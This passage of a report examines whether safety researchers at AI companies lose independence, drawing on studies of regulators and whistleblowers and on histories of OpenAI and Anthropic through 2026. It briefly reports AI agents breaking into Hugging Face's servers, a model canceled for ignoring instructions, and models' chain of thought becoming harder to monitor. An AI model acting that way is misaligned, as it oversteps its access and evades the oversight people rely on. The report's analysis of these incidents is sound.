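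The results look different for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who went on to firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28 percent higher for lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization than for those who joined a typical firm.

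Lawyers in Washington, who had better access to senior officials, showed some signs of leniency, as did those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The researchers also had no data on investigations that ended without charges, where a favor would be easiest to hide. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point to The New York Times, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on whether departures weaken the SEC inconclusive.

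Differences in the jobs and in the studies' methods help reconcile the two results. An SEC lawyer who wins a large case gets public credit for it, so being tough helps attract future employers. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that supervisors mostly approve without much scrutiny, and the law firm on the other side sees the examiner's name on every letter. The future employer can therefore see a favor that almost nobody else notices. The comparisons also differed. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann could see whether the same official treated a future employer differently from other firms. An official could be tough in general and still make an exception for a future employer.

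Other evidence is also mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture. Credit-rating analysts gave modestly higher ratings to companies that later hired them, but one study found that analysts who made such moves were more accurate overall.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought it to light. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The method probably understates the employees' share, because a journalist or short seller who got the credit may have had a secret tip from inside the company.

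Employees were best placed to see fraud but had the least to gain from reporting it. More than a third of those who reported it hid their identity. Among those who did not, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't report fraud again. Journalists who broke such stories, by contrast, tended to advance in their careers.

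Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that the 82 percent figure is based on only 17 people. They examined more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money. Retaliation was common in this larger sample too. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21 percent of cases, and in more than a third they said the company had fired them. Companies opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases.

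The long-term damage was smaller than the earlier figures suggest. Whistleblowers' annual income was about $6,500, or 8.6 percent, lower than that of similar colleagues at the same company. Of the 89 whose careers the researchers could follow online, 52 percent found a next job at least as good as the old one. The income figure is rough because it is based on the median income of the neighborhoods where people lived. It also describes people who had a lawyer and the prospect of a reward, which averaged about $140,000.

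Financial rewards appear to lead more employees to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where the government is a large customer and rewards are often available, but only 14 percent in other industries. They found no sign that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had any effect. Dey and colleagues found that when courts made the rewards more generous, employees filed more lawsuits and a larger share ended in settlements, so the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

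### Ethics staff at technology companies

The research on technology companies is much thinner and depends mainly on interviews. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethical questions about a technology company's products, and argued that these employees have to work within assumptions common in Silicon Valley. Colleagues tend to believe that talented engineers can sort out ethics for themselves, that an ethical problem needs a technical fix, and that the company can do only what the market rewards. An ethics owner who accepts these assumptions can get things done, such as adding a checklist or a review step. But one who thinks the company shouldn't build the product at all has no obvious way to raise this as part of the job.

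Absorption could plausibly begin this way, because the employee adopts the company's terms to be useful. This resembles the effectiveness trap that Thomson described among officials in Washington, although an ethics owner may speak up constantly and give up only the larger objections. The study does not show how often this happens or whether ethics owners' private views change.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They described three obstacles: teams cared most about launching products, managers rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the ethics staff depended on. People who raised problems often did so at their own risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups. These accounts suggest that ethics staff can fail without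 changing their own views, simply because they have to find new allies every few months. The main limitation is that the interviewees were describing their own lack of success, and the researchers could not check how the same products would have turned out with better support for the ethics staff.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly about why the field does so few studies with human participants. Some interviewees also complained about industry. A policy manager at a nonprofit said that AI companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people trust these companies because they believe the best scientists work there. Others saw benefits in working with companies, which have talented researchers and data on how people use their models.

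These are mostly outsiders' opinions, as only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. The more detailed accounts of pressure came from universities. One doctoral student, whose advisor cared only about better benchmark scores and more capable AI, planned to work on other questions while keeping the thesis looking conventional. Another avoided studies with human participants for fear of losing standing as a theorist. A safety researcher who turns down a company job for a university may still face pressure from colleagues and superiors.

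### How much of this applies to safety researchers

The link between sponsorship and favorable results has the best evidence. It probably applies to the safety evaluations that AI companies publish, since a company can choose which tests to run, when to stop and what to release. The size of the effect may be quite different, because drug trials often have similar designs and standard outcomes, while AI evaluations vary widely and change with each generation of models. The medical evidence therefore supports outside testing of a company's claims, but it gives little reason to assume that any particular safety researcher has lost their judgment.

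The patent study is nearly as convincing within its own setting, but it applies less directly to people who already work for an AI company than to government testers and independent evaluators who might want to work for one. The SEC results suggest that such people could behave well if their work is public and a serious finding would improve their reputation. The risk is greater with small decisions that only the company sees, such as whether to describe a worrying result as minor.

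Retaliation against whistleblowers is also well documented, though how much it hurts them in the long run is less clear. A safety researcher with several other job offers might suffer less than most of the employees in these studies. But the studies concern fraud, which is illegal, and many of the whistleblowers could hope for a financial reward. Someone who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous may have no violation to report and no reward to expect.

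Boeing's representatives had the job that most resembles that of a safety researcher who assesses a model before release. Both work for an employer that wants to launch, and both are supposed to object if it shouldn't. Boeing's staff at least had a formal duty to an outside regulator, which many company researchers do not. Researchers in this position seem very likely to feel pressure near a launch. How often they give way is unknown, and the Boeing survey provides no figure that could serve as an estimate.

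Socialization and the normalization of deviance come closest to what this report means by absorption, but they are the hardest to measure. Vaughan's account seems to fit AI companies fairly well, because their staff also see unexpected behavior, study it, decide it is tolerable and then release a model that usually causes no disaster. Gusterson's account may fit less well, because Livermore's scientists could not talk about their work at home, while many AI safety researchers publish papers and have friends at rival companies and among the critics.

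To find out how often safety researchers change their minds for bad reasons, someone would have to record what new employees believe when they join and ask them again every year. The study would also have to include people who leave and a comparison group of people who turned down similar offers.

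## OpenAI: safety staff, departures and influence, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit everyone. The company defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company to raise money, but left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors had a duty to the mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. The scientists in the earlier programs had no such board to appeal to.

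Safety staff seemed to have some influence early on. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and propaganda. It released the model in stages, ending with the full version in November. This was a delay, one of the five outcomes, but it achieved little. Two recent master's graduates had built and released their own version by August, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Several people who had publicly argued for caution soon left to found Anthropic.

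### The board removes Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors agreed to the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-led its main safety team, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who did not work for the company. The four gave the staff and the public almost no further explanation.

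By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them all jobs. Sutskever signed it too and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

Employees had a lot of money at stake when they decided whether to sign the letter. Investors were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. The sale was in doubt without Altman, and it went ahead after he came back. But many employees also liked Altman, and many were angry at directors who would not explain themselves. Some may have been afraid to be among the few who didn't sign. Any of these motives could have led someone to sign, so we can't tell from the letter how much the equity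 mattered. Gizmodo noticed that some of the safety staff who later left had signed late, if at all. They held equity too, which suggests that money did not decide the matter for everyone.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible because they could go together and keep working. In Hirschman's terms, they used the prospect of exit to strengthen their voice, which nobody at Los Alamos had tried in 1944. They did this in one weekend, against the board that was supposed to hold the company to its mission.

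People still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was about safety. Gizmodo described safety concerns as the reported reason. The Decoder notes that a law firm's investigation later cleared Altman, and according to OpenAI's summary of that review, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular product has alarmed them.

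Altman's dismissal and reinstatement changed nothing about what OpenAI built, and probably weakened the board, since any later director would know what had happened to the directors who dismissed him. Writing in *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They may be right, but they had also handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the outside directors. The employees had not seen it when they chose a side.

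### Superalignment and the missing computers

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. This research takes a lot of computing power because it involves training and testing large models. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

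Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting the computing power it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had by July 2023, and its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. It included no yearly schedule, and nobody outside the company could check it.

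Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike then wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his view that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was redistributing the work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that they did not yet know when future models would meet their bar for safe release, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

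Leike does well on the test for absorption. He is not known to have written down a condition for leaving, but the 2023 promise of computing power served as one, since he could see whether it was kept. He left, and within days he gave the shortage of computing power as one of his reasons. Two weeks later he joined Anthropic to do similar research, so he had evidently lost faith in OpenAI but not in the work. Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, although he had tried to remove its chief executive for dishonesty, and the next month he announced a rival company devoted to safe superintelligence.

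The team published some research but won no lasting safeguard and could not make OpenAI keep its promise. OpenAI still got a year's credit for making the promise, which is legitimation whether or not anyone intended it in July 2023.

Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that others had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had resigned, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. In an interview summarized in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models. After a major security incident he shared it with the board, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. The main stated reason for firing him was a planning document he had shown to outside researchers six months earlier. He said the company told him the security memo was why it fired him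 instead of giving him another warning. This is only his account, but a very similar dispute followed in 2026.

### The exit agreements

Departing employees also had a financial reason to stay quiet. On May 17, 2024, the day Leike published his criticism, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

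Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents containing such provisions that Altman had signed in April 2023. He may have signed them without reading closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company.

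No other objection in OpenAI's history worked so quickly. Kokotajlo's refusal meant he could talk to Piper, and the documents made denial impossible. It probably also helped that the clause threatened the savings of every employee, including those with no interest in safety. The change made objecting less risky for everyone who came later, but it was not a reform, since OpenAI's models and safeguards stayed the same. In September 2026 an OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

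### Safety teams after 2024

Weeks after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical decisions. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Altman would lead it, which meant he would help judge his own company's releases. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, became chair. OpenAI said the committee had the formal power to hold back a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

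Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of AGI had left OpenAI by August 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, reports that only two of the five technical staff on the original committee still had similar jobs: the head of security, Matt Knight, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

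Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he complained that OpenAI had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He also thought he could warn people more credibly from outside, since they often dismiss industry warnings as hype. This is an unusual drawback of staying, and it differs from the case of Thomson's colleagues, who lent the war credibility.

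In September 2024 OpenAI created another team, mission alignment, to promote its founding purpose. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up the team in early 2026 and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team had lasted less than a year and a half, compared with ten months for superalignment.

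These reorganizations do not prove that OpenAI did less safety work. Researchers spread across other teams may work closer to the people who train the models, and by 2026 the company had staff writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. But a scattered group has no senior manager whose only job is to secure computing power for it. Each change also makes it harder to tell whether the company kept its promises to a safety team, because that team no longer exists.

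In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). The decision could reflect the influence of safety staff, but nobody has said publicly who argued for it. OpenAI may also have had ordinary commercial reasons, since a model that ignores instructions is a poor product.

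### Researchers push on policy

By the fall of 2026, some of OpenAI's researchers seemed to have more influence over its politics than Leike had ever had over how it allocated computing power. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) described a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and its rivals who challenged executives and shaped policy. She attributed their power to the scarcity of top researchers, as competition for them had driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

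Her clearest example was a political donation. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group. It campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Some researchers openly criticized the donation. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. The donations had become "so much of a distraction", he said (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Drawing on internal messages, Lovely (2026) credited employees with the reversal in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

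Messages from the time are better evidence than later recollections, and Brockman's explanation fits the story, since angry colleagues are a large distraction. But there had also been a public backlash. The effect on the elections was limited, since the group had already spent tens of millions of dollars and the vote was about five weeks away. The money was also the Brockmans' own, so he could change his mind without changing anything at OpenAI.

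Curi reports that OpenAI had recently backed an Illinois bill requiring transparency from AI companies and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told her they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it was advancing ultimately drove the company's positions.

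Both explanations come from people with a reason to prefer them. Researchers would like to have been influential, and a company negotiating with governments would not like to seem ruled by its staff. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which gives the employees' account some support because the source disliked the result. But the company had other reasons to back regulation. In July its own AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and by late September federal regulators were reportedly investigating its safety practices. Curi's sources also said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. OpenAI might well have backed an Illinois bill for these reasons, without any pressure from researchers. Its last-minute support in California is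 harder to judge, since a company may join late because it lost an argument with its staff or because the bill looked likely to pass.

On the public evidence, the researchers probably deserve part of the credit for the change. If so, they contributed to a safeguard that OpenAI would find hard to drop quietly, because a state would enforce it.

### Three firings in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a program manager on the safety team, Jasmine Wang. All three had been posting about the dangers of AI. In September Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 percent.

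The outside group in the dispute is METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was its technical contact at the company. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another program can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. New training methods can make it less revealing. Korbak had been trying to find out why the chain of thought had become less revealing in OpenAI's Astra models.

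OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for handling sensitive information outside company procedures and breaking "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It has not published the details. The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator, but OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR when Forlini (2026) asked about the case for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On October 9, OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

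The three responded in separate posts and in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said a manager had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR had been his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its rules during the investigation, which had no precedent. Balesni said that he had removed sensitive details from what he shared with other companies, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with executives and board members. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message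 by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about Astra's monitorability to the press.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether the firings were fair. By the letter's own account, Balesni shared materials with outsiders and Wang opened an email not meant for her, so the company may have had real violations to cite. OpenAI also left alone hundreds of other employees who had criticized the race to build AI, 394 of whom, by the letter's count, had signed a July petition for slower development. That is evidence against the idea that it fired these three just for their criticism. But two of the three had also worked with outsiders who could check or limit what OpenAI did, as Aschenbrenner had in a small way when he shared his planning document. Safety researchers who do that work have to share information, and if the rules are vague,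 the company can later find a violation in almost anything they share. The letter includes a request for OpenAI to state the rules clearly, which would help whichever side was right.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators less access. Altman had promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", after Anthropic announced a similar plan. The first fear proved wrong when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR as one of four organizations that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

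The second was more accurate. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but judged that the program did not meet Altman's promise. Still, the program is a safeguard OpenAI lacked a year earlier. Its published rules include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, a sensible precaution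 given how patent examiners treated their future employers. It is unknown whether the firings made the access narrower, since the company might have restricted it anyway to protect its secrets.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Six days later OpenAI published some of those secrets voluntarily. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki released the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average penalty for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

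loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

Pachocki argued that this number tracks a model's general intelligence better than tests of particular skills do, because surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. He expected "further transformative capabilities" once the loss on OpenAI's test data reached about 0.68 to 0.7, but said he did not know what they would be. He proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross the first limit until people had reached a definite milestone in understanding and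 monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for reading the chain of thought. The companies would then agree on the next limit.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent. The test data was a small amount of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement.

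Critics found several problems with using loss as a limit on training. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total penalty of 700, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 and the one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.54. Anthropic would therefore reach an unadjusted limit first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy and that nobody had proposed a specific number.

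The objection that loss covers only the first stage of training is harder to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later training, and a limit on loss in 2023 would have allowed all of it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, added that a company could deliberately worsen its score with little harm to the abilities it cared about, and preferred a cap on computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also raised the problem of later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in response on December 4.

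The common limit is still a proposal, so it does not yet count as a safeguard or a delay. The disclosure is more than a statement of intent, because OpenAI gave competitors useful information that it cannot take back. The disclosure also prompted a rival to make its own within two weeks.

The fired researchers may have contributed to this. In their letter, they credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" for deliberately slower development, and Balesni had been working on an agreement among companies about the same loss of monitorability that Pachocki wanted to tie the limits to. But Pachocki had spoken publicly about that problem before, and they quote him approvingly in the letter. He may have reached the idea on his own, or with help from colleagues still at OpenAI.

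### A safety job or a scarce skill

Pachocki runs OpenAI's research, including the work that makes its models more powerful, which is typical of the people who got their way. Leike ran the safety team, was well known, and could point to a public promise, yet he could not get the computers. Toner and McCauley had legal authority over the whole company and lost to its staff in a weekend. The employees who won in 2023 were mostly engineers and researchers whom OpenAI could not have replaced. According to Curi, the researchers who pressed for regulation in 2026 had the same advantage.

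Being hard to replace therefore seems to have mattered more than having a safety job, but numbers mattered too. OpenAI could fire three people in October, whereas losing the 394 who had signed the petition would have crippled it. No comparable threat to quit over the firings has become public, although employees had made one three years earlier. Safety staff can also be hard to replace themselves. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, so his skills were in demand, but this did not protect him once the company decided it no longer trusted him.

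Researchers who are scarce have leverage, and they can use it for any goal. In 2023 OpenAI's researchers used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board distrusted, and in 2026 some of them used it to support regulation. The safety staff mostly contributed knowledge of what to ask for. For example, somebody had to notice that the models were becoming harder to monitor before anyone else at the company could object.

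Employees' leverage may not last. METR reported in November that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models, and OpenAI has strong reasons to do the same. As AI takes over more of the research, the companies will need fewer of the people whose departure they now fear.

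## Anthropic: a company founded by people who left over safety

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

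Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for medical research, but Anthropic's founders left one AI program to start another. As its executives, they could make decisions that Jan Leike could only request at OpenAI, such as how much computing power to devote to safety. They had no superiors to ignore them or wear them down, so if anything absorbed them, it was competition with other AI companies.

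### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls the founders' theory the "Race to the Top". The theory, as Amodei (2026) explains it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that Anthropic builds powerful models carefully, publishes its safety methods, and adopts practices that researchers and customers value. Rivals then copy the methods and match the practices, partly to avoid losing people. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in it.

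Amodei admits that while the leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

There is some evidence of the upward pull. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Governments deserve part of the credit, because many of the companies published their policies after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. Anthropic published its policy when OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the leading model, so the best example of the strategy's success doesn't show that Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei himself says the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is behind.

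Anthropic moved toward the lead anyway. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024 and quit in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding its advance. Eventually, he says, it came to see it as desirable to make progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems.

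One early decision, made before Zarkesh arrived, fits his account. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first model, Claude, by roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first, in November 2022.

The founders' two main reasons for leading already existed in 2021. They distrusted the other companies, and they could see that a leader would have more influence than a follower. To justify the change of strategy, they would need to have learned since then that Anthropic's lead does more to make rivals safer than to speed them up. Nobody has measured this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this isn't worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's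 safety standard far too low.

### What the first policy promised

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), an idea it borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

- ASL-1 models, such as a chess program, pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe.
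- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at this level.
- ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could begin to copy themselves and operate without human help.
- Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels for later and promised to define the tests for each one before training models at the level below.

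Each level required stronger protections against theft and misuse. If Anthropic's ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to protect them, it would "pause the scaling" or delay releasing them. According to a footnote, another company's dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described the policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause perhaps its most notable part.

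The promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

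In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 protections to a new model for the first time. These include stronger security against theft and programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. That same month Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated thieves among its own employees, saying the models' abilities did not warrant that protection.

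### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

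The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing protections among its own commitments, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

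- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

Anthropic decides whether either situation applies. It expects a close race against at least one careless competitor, and it has not promised to delay in that case. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was right.

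In exchange, the company promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally. It also promised a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and promised not to use contracts like OpenAI's former exit agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. A later revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, ask for outside reviews of the risk reports.

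Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the changes at first but came to view them more favorably. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work, and that if the problem is collective action, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

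Anthropic partly addressed that last criticism. In June, Amodei argued for faster political action in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company published a proposal for binding federal rules. According to The Decoder, the rules would require developers to hire an independent evaluator and allow a government agency to block risky models.

The test for absorption applies unusually well to Anthropic because the company wrote down in advance what would make it stop. Its main reason for withdrawing its promise to stop does badly on that test. Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might not be careful, since it wrote a footnote and an emergency exception about that possibility.

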